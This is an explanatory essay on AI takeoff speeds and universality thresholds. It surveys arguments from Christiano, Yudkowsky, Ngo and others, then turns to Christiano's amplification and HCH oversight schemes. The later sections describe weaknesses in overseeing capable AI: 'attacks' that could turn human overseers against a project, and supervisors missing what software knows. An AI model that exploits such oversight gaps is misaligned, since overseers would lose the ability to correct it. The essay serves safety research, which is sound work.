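# Universality thresholds and whether crossing one makes AI progress discontinuous

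## What is a universality threshold, and why might crossing one make AI progress jump?

A universality threshold is a level of generality above which a learning system can reach arbitrarily high ability given enough time, and below which it eventually gets stuck, however long it keeps trying. The idea comes up in debates about how abruptly AI will change the world, because humans seem to be above such a threshold and chimpanzees below it. If AI systems start out below it too, one of them will some day be the first to cross it. The question is whether AI progress would jump at that moment or the crossing would pass almost unnoticed.

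Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback, discussed the question in his February 2018 blog essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expects fairly gradual change, a position he took over from the economist Robin Hanson, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Takeoff speeds* considers several arguments for an abrupt change: that humans outstripped chimpanzees very quickly, that AI still lacks some "secret sauce", that understanding tends to come all at once, and that an AI able to improve itself would quickly outpace everyone else. The universality threshold is another of these arguments and gets only a few paragraphs.

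Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the best-known defender of the abrupt view, later went through those paragraphs with their author in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano disagrees there with a tempting argument for a leap, which treats a weak AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks every year. On this view, AI was below the threshold in 2018 and will surely be above it once the handicap reaches zero, so it has to cross somewhere in between, and people expect the leap at that point. Christiano thinks this is wrong mainly because designers who find generality useful will accept trade-offs to get it early, while their systems are still weak.

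### Universality in computers

The term comes from the theory of computation. A simple pocket calculator has a fixed set of operations, so it can't play chess however long it runs. A programmable computer with enough memory and time can run any program that any other computer can run, because it can run a program that imitates the other machine step by step.

In *Linux/4004* (2025), the programmer Dmitry Grinberg describes how he got Debian Linux, a full modern operating system, to run on an Intel 4004, a chip from 1971 with 2,300 transistors. Intel developed the chip for a calculator. It handles four bits at a time and can add and subtract, but it has no AND or OR instruction. So Grinberg wrote a program for it that imitates a later, more capable processor, gave it extra memory, and ran Linux on the imitated processor. Booting took 4.76 days. A simple list of files appeared 16 hours after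 he typed the command, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU*. A modern laptop boots in under a minute. Given enough memory, the 4004 can run the same programs as the laptop, but it is far too slow to replace it.

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), more than ten years before Christiano's essay, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, a level of capability "at which a program can improve itself without limit". He distinguished this from speed. If someone wrote software that equaled a human mind, ten more years of cheaper and faster chips, at the rate Hall assumed, would let the same software do the same tasks a thousand times as fast. It could read a book in a second and finish a college course in ten minutes. Hall admitted that it is hard not to call such a mind stronger than ours. But any limit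 on what it could ever learn would be unchanged.

The physicist David Deutsch uses the word similarly in "The Jump to Universality", the sixth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). One of his examples is Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a machine to print mathematical tables. An operator had to set certain cogs for each table. Babbage realised that punched cards could set them instead, and then that a machine able to punch its own cards and choose which card to read next could compute anything a human clerk could. This second machine used much the same mechanical principles as the first, so a modest change in design allowed an unlimited range of tasks. But Babbage never finished it, and the jump had no effect on the Victorian economy.

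### Fast and slow takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from having a modest effect on the world to transforming it. Christiano proposed judging how abrupt it is by world output, the total value of what the world's economies produce. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if a one-year doubling, or some more abrupt transformation, arrives without a complete four-year doubling before it.

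The word "complete" matters because an economy that doubles in a single year has also at least doubled over any four-year period containing that year, assuming it didn't shrink in the other three. Without the requirement that the four-year period finish first, every takeoff would count as slow.

Some arithmetic helps. At 3% growth a year, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. So Christiano's test amounts to asking whether the world spends a few years growing at something like six times its usual pace before things get really wild. In his sketch of a fast takeoff, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. (Yudkowsky objects to world output as the gauge, since he expects it to stay on trend right up until AI ends the world.)

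What people in this debate call a "slow" takeoff would still be very fast. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to last only a few years, with the world changing very quickly throughout, and he has put the chance of a fast one at around 30%. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the one a millimetre away but the slope is still dangerously steep. Davidson's model has AI going from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that.

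### The argument, step by step

Written out as premises, the case for a jump at the threshold goes like this:

1. General learning ability has a threshold. Learners above it can reach any level of ability in time, and learners below it cannot.
2. Humans are above the threshold and chimpanzees are below it, although their brains are much alike.
3. AI is now below the threshold and will one day cross it.
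4. A system that crosses the threshold gains abruptly.

The conclusion is that AI will take off fast when it crosses.

People have long doubted the first premise. Hall reports that many AI researchers spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistaken belief that a program could keep improving itself indefinitely. Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where the field began, but for the next fifty years every program that learned from its own results stopped improving at some disappointing level. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, which is that any learner needs some built-in bias about which patterns to expect. Learning is general but hopelessly slow when that bias is weak, and a stronger bias speeds it up by narrowing what can be learned, so perhaps any learner fast enough to be useful must have limits.

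Science persuaded Hall otherwise. One person can get stuck on a wrong leaning for life, but a community of scientists can try many leanings and keep whichever fits, and Hall saw no upper bound on what such a community could learn in the long run. This supports the first premise but makes the second, that humans are above the threshold, less clear. Hall thought the average individual might be just below it, in which case the premise is true of humanity but may not be true of most humans.

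People usually support the second premise by contrasting humans with chimpanzees. Hall remarks that chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), restates the argument. It points out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and that ours is three or four times larger but has no special "engineering" module to explain the moon landings.

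The third premise was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. Whether today's systems are above the threshold depends a good deal on how broadly one interprets "given enough time".

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the vaguest because it does not specify what the system gains.

### What exactly would jump?

A discontinuity is a jump much larger than the earlier trend predicts. The jump could be in at least three things: what a system could eventually learn, what it can do now at a given cost, or how much it changes the world in a year.

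Yudkowsky separates technology, cognition and impact, and warns that a smooth change in one needn't produce a smooth change in the next. He says AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to the AI technology of its day but still broke the trend in how well machines played Go. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, which its predecessor was not. Yet by his account in 2021, neither version had much effect outside the laboratory, so a jump in present ability can leave impact almost unchanged.

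The threshold in premise 1 is defined by what a system could *eventually* learn, while the conclusion, a fast takeoff, is about how much the system affects the world *per year*. Nothing in the first three premises connects the two.

The 4004 shows how wide the gap can be. If someone switched on Grinberg's machine in a world that had only calculators, the range of programs a machine could run, given time, would jump from a short list to every program. That would be a clear discontinuity, but an accountant would be right to keep the calculator, which does sums at once, and the new machine would have no effect on the economy. It would start to matter when somebody made it fast and cheap. How abruptly it mattered would depend on how long that took, which can't be inferred from the machine's universality.

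Some thresholds do seem to produce an explosion. Yudkowsky and the book's supplement both use the example of a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the outcome depends on how many of these, on average, split another atom. The reaction dies out if that number is 0.999 but grows without limit if it is 1.001. A tiny change in the reactor therefore makes an enormous difference to the outcome, even though the individual neutrons are no different.

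When each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last, the reaction grows about 2.7-fold over a thousand generations and about 22,000-fold over ten thousand. This happens very quickly because a neutron generation lasts a small fraction of a second. If each generation took a year, the same reaction would need a thousand years to not quite triple. Crossing the threshold therefore leads to runaway growth, but the speed of that growth also depends on the length of a generation. The amount of reaction hardly changes at the moment of crossing, although its future course does. A learning system might also cross its own threshold with little immediate change.

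So the argument also needs the premise that a system which crosses the threshold is already fast and cheap enough to matter, or soon becomes so. This could well be true. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that AI will first become universal while still weaker than a human, but argues that its builders can then give it a hundred times more computing power, which nobody could do for an early human. He also expects it to start with skills that no primate ever had, such as writing code.

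The prediction of a jump could also be false. Christiano suspected in 2018 that researchers could already build universal AIs if they tried, and that the results would be "really slow". Hall's view is perhaps more telling, because he accepts that a universality threshold exists and still expects a slower takeoff. He argues that early versions of the software would be incomplete and buggy, that even humans take years to grow up and about another decade to become expert in a field, and that unlimited self-improvement would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

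### Why the answer matters

If AI gets more powerful gradually, people can see what goes wrong with weaker systems and practise on them before dangerous ones exist. They may not get that chance if AI's power jumps.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* shows how a developer's plans can depend on whether it expects a jump. The company used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare is to practise for that moment, so OpenAI treated weak systems with outsized caution and at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and plans to make each one safe by learning from the one before.

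MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* calls this confusing and asks what "continuous" means. The question is fair, because smooth growth in computing power, for example, gives nobody any practice if ability jumps at some point. The rehearsal argument works only if the abilities that make a system dangerous appear first in weaker form.

In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that the mere possibility of a threshold is a reason to act early, since nobody knows where one might lie. They expect things to end badly whether takeoff is fast or slow. They compare waiting for clear signs to watching early hominids make fire and saying "Wake me up when they're halfway to the moon."

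*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on Christiano's argument about evolution, says that even fully settling the dispute would change little about safety work, because Christiano's gradual takeoff is still far faster than any mainstream view. That may be right about which research to do today, but it seems less right about the years just before powerful AI, when having even two or three years to make mistakes with weaker systems would be much better than having none.

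## Why does Christiano expect no jump, and does human evolution count against him?

Christiano doesn't dispute that there is a universality threshold. He disputes that the first AI to cross it will be much good at anything.

Designers can choose what to sacrifice, and in the passage that he and Yudkowsky argue over, Christiano names cost and speed as things they would give up for universality. If a slow, expensive, rather dim universal system is more useful than a quick narrow one, somebody will build it long before anyone can build a universal system that is also quick and clever. If it isn't more useful, crossing the threshold doesn't make usefulness jump. Crossing would matter enormously in the handicapped-human picture that Christiano rejects, where one handicap holds back every ability at once and universality arrives last, in a system that already matches people at most other things.

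That is how he could think in 2018 that universal AIs were already possible. He thought nobody had built one because universality did little to improve performance at that stage. He said the argument for this was too complicated for the essay, and that his case didn't depend on it.

A reader restated Christiano's position as a claim about trade-offs, and Christiano called the summary accurate. Among the AIs that researchers could build in a given year, the best designs lie along a frontier where more generality means less speed. The claim is that research pushes this frontier outwards slowly and continuously. The most famous AI of the day may still switch from a fast, narrow design to a slow, general one, which would look like a sudden jump, but somebody could have made that switch earlier if it had been worthwhile.

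Suppose a lab builds a universal learner that costs 1,000 times as much as the usual way of doing the same work, and its cost halves every year. After five years it still costs about 31 times as much, and after ten it reaches parity, because ten halvings divide the cost by 1,024. But the gap varies by task. If the learner starts at 30 times the usual cost for work that needs a scarce specialist, it is worth using there after about five years. If it starts at 30,000 times for work that a cheap purpose-built program does well, that takes about fifteen. So the effect on the economy builds up over a decade, starting about five years after the system became universal.

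Faster cost declines would shorten this timeline. If the cost fell tenfold every year, parity would take three years, and only three years would separate the early tasks from the late ones. If Christiano's reply is right, there is no jump at the threshold, but the speed of progress afterwards still depends on how fast costs fall.

### A missing insight

A jump could still happen if no amount of money could achieve universality until somebody had one particular idea. Christiano thinks this is unlikely. He says technologies have rarely worked that way, and that past uses of AI, which seem to him the closest comparison, depended relatively little on key insights. The biggest exception he acknowledges is nuclear weapons.

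The researcher Carl Shulman agrees with Christiano in the 2021 exchange *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, citing data that the research group AI Impacts gathered on jumps in past technologies. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case in those data, but Shulman says the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. He sees no jump in AI software as large as ten years' progress in one year.

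Another reader suggested that a new algorithm might suddenly make a whole class of problems tractable. Christiano replied that he knew of no such case with significant economic impact. He said even one would change his view a bit, and that it would change a lot if such cases were common. The reader could offer only a niche, unpublished example, and thought such leaps happen mostly on problems few people care about. That makes some sense, since people have usually already found the big gains on popular problems.

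The dispute continues, now with language models as the background. In the discussion under *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*, one commenter argues that Christiano's points would hold even for a wholly new kind of AI. Such an AI, the commenter says, would first work only at massive computational scale and would then take a reasonable amount of time to pass through the human range. Somebody with a far bigger cluster would have a system that automates big chunks of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

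This seems a good answer to the worry about a lone inventor in a basement, but a weaker one if the idea comes to a company that already owns the big cluster. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raises this problem in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. If new ideas are worth more when more computing power is available, an idea found late will produce a bigger jump than the same idea found early. Ngo tentatively guesses that computing power used to substitute for ideas in AI, and that each may now multiply the other's effect.

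### What evolution was selecting for

The gap between chimpanzees and humans looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, and Christiano calls it the best argument for a fast takeoff. ("Chimp" in this debate is shorthand for the ancestor that humans and chimpanzees shared about six million years ago.) He says that if an early general AI were like a chimp, it wouldn't be very useful, and the step from there to something like a human would probably be abrupt.

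Christiano's answer, the selection argument, is that human ability rose abruptly because evolution wasn't selecting for it, whereas AI designers select for usefulness. A chimp's success depends very little on designing technology, doing science or building up culture. The traits that help a chimp must overlap somewhat with those that make a scientist, or humans would never have appeared. But the overlap is small enough that a simple change might make chimps far better at technology without making them noticeably more successful as chimps, so natural selection wouldn't favor it. When the creature or its surroundings change and the skill becomes useful, selection for it starts quite suddenly. Christiano admits that something similar often happens inside a single AI training run, but he doesn't think it happens to the field as a whole, because AI designers always care whether their systems are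 useful.

In answer to an objection he raises himself, Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting for our kind of ability all along, even though it always selects for fitness and humans have taken over the world. He gives two reasons. First, evolution can't look ahead, so it doesn't favor a trait now because the trait would greatly help an animal's distant descendants. Second, it acts on individuals, while most of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. A person who passes on knowledge to the next generation barely gains from doing so.

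He also argues that the more plausible the selection story was beforehand, the less we can learn about AI from the jump between apes and humans. Suppose someone who had never heard of humans gave the story a one-in-three chance of being true, and suppose the story, if true, makes a jump like ours certain. Then the jump had at least a one-in-three chance of happening, whatever the nature of intelligence. By Bayes' rule, seeing the jump can at most triple the probability of any rival theory, such as the theory that intelligence inherently comes in leaps. With a prior probability of *p* for the selection story, the limit is a factor of 1/*p*.

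These arguments mean that human evolution is only weak evidence against Christiano, but they give no positive reason to expect smooth progress, because aiming at something doesn't guarantee getting there gradually. The builders of the atomic bomb were aiming at a bigger explosion, and explosive power still jumped. Gradual progress also requires a series of slightly better designs, each useful enough to build.

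### Ngo's test

Ngo asks whether such a series existed for culture, which he considers central to human success. He splits the selection argument into two claims. He gives a 50% chance that a simple change could have made chimps or some other animal far better at building culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. By "simple" he means, roughly, something that 100,000 years of moderate selection for the beginnings of culture could produce.

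If the argument needs both claims and they are independent, it has a 15% chance of succeeding. A reader made this calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards fast takeoff. Ngo replied that this far down a chain of sub-arguments, he is no longer confident that he is arguing about the right thing, and that the discussion now leaves out most of the relevant considerations. That seems fair, and it is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

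Ngo thinks chimps have pretty good memory and social skills but seriously lack language, imitation and teaching. Parrots can form words but have nothing like a language. Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gives each a probability of being the most important.

Ngo gives 45% to the explanation that fits Christiano best, which is that culture would have helped but selection didn't favour it. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and listeners have to worry about lies and about whether anyone will return a favour. Yet Ngo notes that plenty of altruistic behaviour overcame these obstacles, often by starting among relatives, so it is odd that culture didn't if it was so valuable. He keeps his estimate high because of a thought experiment in which a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could plausibly give chimps useful cultural skills.

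Christiano puts a 40% probability on the possibility that culture isn't very useful to an animal that lacks near-human abilities in other respects. He draws on work by Lewis and Laland on how faithfully learners copy a skill. If each learner copies it correctly with probability *p*, and the first failure ends the chain, the expected number of animals in the chain is 1/(1 − *p*). Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length from 10 to 20, and raising it to 99% makes it 100. A modest improvement in copying accuracy makes skills last far longer, which allows more time for the next improvement to occur.

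A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does, so the number of teachable skills could grow smoothly even if each one appears abruptly. Ngo called this a good point, but thought that fidelity matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others. Suppose a technique has ten parts. A learner who copies each part correctly 90% of the time will get the whole technique right 35% of the time, and at 95% this rises to 60%. The increase is steep but smooth. Each time engineers halved the error rate, they would roughly double the number of parts that could be copied with the same overall reliability.

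The remaining 15% goes to the idea that cultural skills are too complex to evolve before advanced general and social skills. Human infants' ability to learn language may be an example. If so, AI systems could also gain an important skill quickly once they have its prerequisites, no matter how hard developers had tried to produce it earlier.

Culture also bears on what improved so suddenly in humans. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain making only two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection shifts the mix of genes slightly. Without culture, most of what an animal learns dies with it, whereas culture turns some of that learning into better training material for the next generation. If this was the main human advantage, humans pulled ahead more by keeping what they learned than through a great leap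 in each person's mind. AI systems have had much of that advantage from the start, because they train on what humans wrote down.

*Homo sapiens* lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. That delay is very short by evolutionary standards, but it still means humans had the right sort of brain long before they had much effect on the planet.

### Is it the target or the selector?

Ngo's lower figure, 30%, concerns human oversights. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*, so the field can neglect a powerful idea for years. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimps.

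Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thinks this misses the point. In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he writes that the argument depends on what is being optimised for, not on humans being better optimisers than evolution. Even if AI designers were as dumb as natural selection, he would expect gradual progress as long as they kept judging systems by how useful they are.

His analogy is a physics student who one day needs abstract algebra and learns it very fast because of years of practice with related mathematics. The student's skill at algebra would jump without a jump in their skill at physics. It would be strange to call the years without algebra an oversight, because the student was trying to learn physics.

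Ngo answered that saying evolution wasn't selecting for culture is roughly equivalent to saying it was selecting for fitness badly, since culture eventually turned out to be very good for fitness. Christiano's own remarks about the limits of evolution use the second description. Shah granted that this isn't wrong but thought it unhelpful, and asked whether a monkey born with a little proto-culture would really have more children.

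They also disagree about a cleaner, hypothetical experiment in which people breed monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilisation. Shah, like Christiano, expects the monkeys' progress to be much smoother than ours was. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt as ours.

Shah seems right about what the selection argument says, but he also says a convincing case that humans are *not* selecting for the relevant abilities would change his mind. Ngo's essay contains the beginnings of such a case. Developers can't directly train a system to be useful in every way they care about. They train it on what they can measure and hope the rest follows, as it did with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which learned to predict text and turned out to do much else. If the abilities that matter most are side effects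 of training, they can jump for the same reason human abilities did. But developers still choose which finished systems to develop further, which evolution could not do for culture, and people can fill in for whatever an AI does badly. Both should make usefulness grow somewhat more smoothly, even when a particular ability jumps.

### Average people and von Neumann

The chimp may be the wrong comparison. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) describes an argument that the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a chimp is immense, while the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial. On this view, if AI takes a decade to get from mouse to chimp, it might then pass the average person one day and Einstein the next.

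A reader put a version of this to Christiano in 2018, using the mathematician John von Neumann as an example. People of average IQ have brains about the size of von Neumann's but are much worse at making technology. Christiano conceded that the selection argument is weaker here, because evolution comes closer to selecting humans for technical aptitude than it ever did with chimps.

His main answer was that what human differences imply about AI depends on why people differ. If the differences come mostly from harmful mutations, they are very weak evidence about AI, since enough defects can put a person anywhere between genius and a coma. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* likewise argues that new mutations and the selection against them would maintain a wide spread of ability however hard it was to design a better brain. Such differences would be more informative if the harm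 done by a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of a typical improvement. If people differ instead because their brains make different trade-offs, we can learn something about human psychology from that, but not much about AI unless one side of the trade-off is something like computing power.

Christiano also noted that machines took a long time to cross the range of human ability in chess and arithmetic. The range seemed narrowest for recognising images and speech, which evolution has strongly selected for, and in 2018 he suspected that AI might cross it quickly for language too.

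He then used running as an example. In one half-marathon, being four standard deviations faster than average meant going about 50% faster, so he checked how long the land speed record took to improve by each further 50% or so. It went from 40 miles an hour in 1898 to 60 in 1899, 90 in 1904, 135 in 1922, 200 in 1927, 300 in 1935 and 450 in 1964. The steps were closer together than he had expected, and he admitted that the analogy seemed to undermine his point. He guessed that human ability covers a large part of the possible range in about half of all skills. By the same rule as before, that limits the update to a factor of two.

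### How much of the difference is brain size?

If humans are mainly chimps with bigger brains, there may be no special insight separating the two for AI researchers to discover. Shulman leans this way, partly because of how brain mass grows with neuron count. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that rodent brain mass grows with the number of neurons to the power of 1.6, while primate brain mass grows with that number to the power of only 1.1. Ten times as many neurons therefore makes a rodent brain about 40 times heavier but a primate brain only about 13 times heavier. This lets primates support many more neurons, and the shorter distances between them also allow faster communication.

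This helps to explain why elephants aren't the dominant species. An elephant's brain weighs about 2.5 times as much as a human's and has three times the neurons, but 98% of those are in the cerebellum, where they seem to control the trunk. The human cerebral cortex has three times as many neurons as the elephant's, in half the mass. Shulman adds that extra intelligence is probably much less useful to an animal without hands. He suggests a factor of four to ten, which would explain why so few lineages have evolved high intelligence.

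Among humans, though, brain volume explains only about 9% to 16% of the variation in cognitive ability (a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4), and Shulman says it accounts for a minority of the genetic influences. Other influences might include curiosity, the length of childhood and the harmful mutations that Christiano mentioned. Brain size varies much less among people than between people and chimps, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of a threefold increase. Shulman himself says the scaling view is "not cleanly and conclusively shown".

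It isn't obvious which side the scaling view helps. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross the threshold. But AI developers have scaled up their models by that much many times, and could see the result each time. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the 2021 exchange, asked why AI's important change must lie in the future if evolution's was an old one that let primate or bird brains scale well. AI's might have been the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for training them. In that case, AI researchers found it decades ago and have been scaling it up since.

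## Can human reasoning be amplified without limit, and why does Wei Dai doubt it?

Christiano also needs a universality threshold for his own safety research, where the learner is a person or a machine that imitates one. His plan for building a powerful AI that people can trust is to start with a weak assistant and improve it through what he calls amplification. An agent splits a hard question into parts, gives each part to a copy of itself and combines the answers.

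In one of his examples, someone asks an assistant whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water, and the assistant doesn't know. The person then asks easier questions. The assistant answers that solubility is measured by how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed amount of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or two kilograms of sugar. From these answers, the person can conclude that sugar is between five and six times as soluble, which the assistant couldn't have worked out alone.

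This is slow, so the next step is to train a new assistant to give the combined answers directly. The person then amplifies that assistant in the same way, and so on.

The ideal version is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without end. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, nobody ever does any work. A commenter called Vaniver explained that the scheme can work if Hugh answers what he can and splits up the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would prove it and give each one to a copy. The copies might split their lemmas again, until the pieces are small enough to prove.

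Another commenter, cousin_it, asked how hard a problem ten levels of people could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion people, who together spend three million years thinking. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along references to things too big to read. He said most people were less optimistic, and cousin_it pointed out that a day isn't enough to get fluent in calculus.

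### Which starting points lead all the way up?

The threshold question now takes a second form: from which starting agents can repeated amplification reach every level of ability?

Christiano calls an agent C reachable from an agent A if amplified A is at least as good as C in any situation likely to come up, or if a chain of such steps leads from A to C. People must be able to build and run each agent along the way efficiently. An obstruction divides the agents into a lower and a higher set, where amplifying an agent in the lower set never makes it as good as one in the higher set. Ideally there would be no obstructions, and even an assistant that does nothing would be a good enough starting point, because the person amplifying it brings their own abilities.

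He gives an artificial example of an obstruction. Suppose you read a person a string of ones and zeros, one digit a second, and the person then says yes or no according to a pattern so irregular that the only way to learn the answer is to read them the whole string. If the person has only N seconds, no team of copies of the person can find the answer for a string of N + 1 digits. This doesn't matter if the answers are noise, but if they contain information about how to make good predictions, a rival AI that has that information may win.

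Yudkowsky suspects that real obstructions are much lower down. His *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) discusses AlphaGo, which Christiano had offered as a model. AlphaGo searches ahead, learns to predict what the search will find, and then searches again from this better starting point. Yudkowsky imagines another Go program that improves somewhat with more thinking time but eventually levels off. A copy trained to jump straight to its final opinion would save time but level off at the same point. So amplification needs something that could already become very smart if it thought for long enough. Christiano agrees that amplification can't beat letting a person think forever, but he doesn't find this much of a limit because he expects people to converge on good enough answers, even if each has only a short time.

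Yudkowsky's test case is a team whose members know arithmetic, can learn algebra by the evening, and then stop for good. He asks how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that makes little sense without calculus. They could move symbols around by rote to carry out a program that none of them understands, which would work for the same reason an Intel 4004 can run Linux. But the thinking would happen in the program, and the people's good intentions would not influence the result.

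So the kind of universality that computers have is easy to get here, but it isn't enough, because Christiano needs the members' small bits of understanding to add up to a large understanding. He said his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by experiment.

### Why the questions have to be small

Some arguments, threats or strange images may be able to turn a helpful person against the project. Christiano calls these attacks. Ten copies of a person are no safer than one, since an attack that works on one works on all of them, and a bigger tree of copies gives an attack more chances to occur. He proposes showing each copy only very small questions, hoping they are too simple to contain an attack.

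For this to work, splitting a question has to produce simpler ones. Christiano sketches a measure of simplicity based on a person who makes up questions at random. If µ(Q) is the chance of getting question Q, then the complexity of Q is −log µ(Q), so common questions are simple. Half the time, the person picks a random question and then one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. "When did it happen?" comes up in answering a huge number of questions about causes and effects, so it is more common than any of them.

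If all the parent questions are equally likely, a sub-question with more than 2N parents is sure to be simpler than they are, where N is the number of sub-questions per question. If N is 16, the sub-question needs more than 32 parents, so it has to leave out about five bits of information about which parent it came from. Christiano says this can't be the right definition, but it does show what an argument for safety might look like.

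He felt pretty safe with about 10⁸ possible inputs and pretty unsafe with 10³⁰. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares these numbers to phrases and images. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases and roughly 10³⁰ possible seven-word phrases. For greyscale images, the same numbers correspond to about six and 24 pixels.

According to the same essay, a lookup table could replace anyone working under these limits, because you could write down what the person does with each possible input. At 30 seconds an entry, 10⁸ entries would take about 400 working years, which is feasible for a large company. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer".

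Christiano argues that if humans are above the universality threshold, an impoverished overseer can be too, if it is a table covering every question a person could put into words in a lifetime. But that table would be absurdly large and could be full of attacks. He thinks finding a small one probably takes a better understanding of intelligence than we have. He thought that if amplification works, it is about equally likely to rely on a small core of reasoning that people understand or a messy one learned from humans.

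Christiano's evidence that small pieces of reasoning can accomplish a lot comes from a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One might say it's a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend that with a narrower claim, such as that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on. If the disagreement comes down to a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano believed an honest debater could win quite easily. This is encouraging, but the debaters had seen the whole image, whereas a team of impoverished overseers would have to find such claims without anyone seeing all of it.

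### When does one system know everything that another knows?

A team supervising capable software needs all the information the software has, or it may miss something the software does. In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tries to make this requirement precise. He calls a question-answering system ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation it is set to examine.

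The system's beliefs are defined as the answers it gives to questions. A computation may not be able to answer questions, so people have to ascribe beliefs to it based on its behaviour. If they assume that a chess program is trying to win, its moves may imply that it believes Black is winning. They could also assume that it is trying to play like a human, and ascribe different beliefs. The system has to be better informed than the computation under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the computation. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is the least formal part of the definition.

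He can't require the better-informed party to be closer to the truth about everything. If a die has landed on 2 and somebody truthfully tells you the number is even, your probability for a 6 rises from 1/6 to 1/3. You know more, but you're further from the truth about the 6.

So Christiano asks whom an onlooker should trust. Write E for the onlooker's expectations, E1 for the system's and E2 for those ascribed to the computation. The system dominates the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

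E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)].

Whatever the onlooker learns about the two sets of beliefs, their best estimate of X is the estimate they expect the system to give. If they hear that the system forecasts 20 degrees for tomorrow and the computation forecasts 25, they expect 20. The computation's forecast doesn't change their estimate, because they trust that the system has already accounted for anything useful in it.

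No fixed system could dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the system grow with the computation it examines, ideally staying only slightly more powerful. A family of systems is ascription universal if it dominates every computation in this way.

Universality depends on who the onlooker is. A debate judged by Christiano might be universal from his point of view, but one judged by Alice couldn't be, unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knows. He would prefer a definition without an onlooker, but that seems to require a good account of justified belief, and philosophers have long looked for one without finding any he could use.

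This is a difficulty for the impoverished overseer, which lacks knowledge we have and so can't be universal from our point of view. We could judge it from a similarly impoverished point of view, but then we would have to show that this point of view is good enough to keep us safe, which was much of the original question. Christiano thinks this is probably all right, though subtle.

### What gets lost in the pieces

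Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI risk, thinks splitting up tasks may destroy the human abilities it is meant to preserve. He gives the example of an expert translator, who has learned from a great many sentences but can't explain most of that knowledge. The translator can use it only by reading a sentence and translating it.

When translating "The fisherman sat on the bank" into French, someone who sees only "bank" can't tell whether to write *banque* or *rive*. A team can solve this by having one member ask who is sitting there and another ask where fishermen usually sit. Questions that would recover a sentence's tone are much harder to think of.

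Christiano accepts the loss and proposes to split tasks anyway. After enough rounds, he says, the overseer may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. The team would then have to get its knowledge of French from outside sources.

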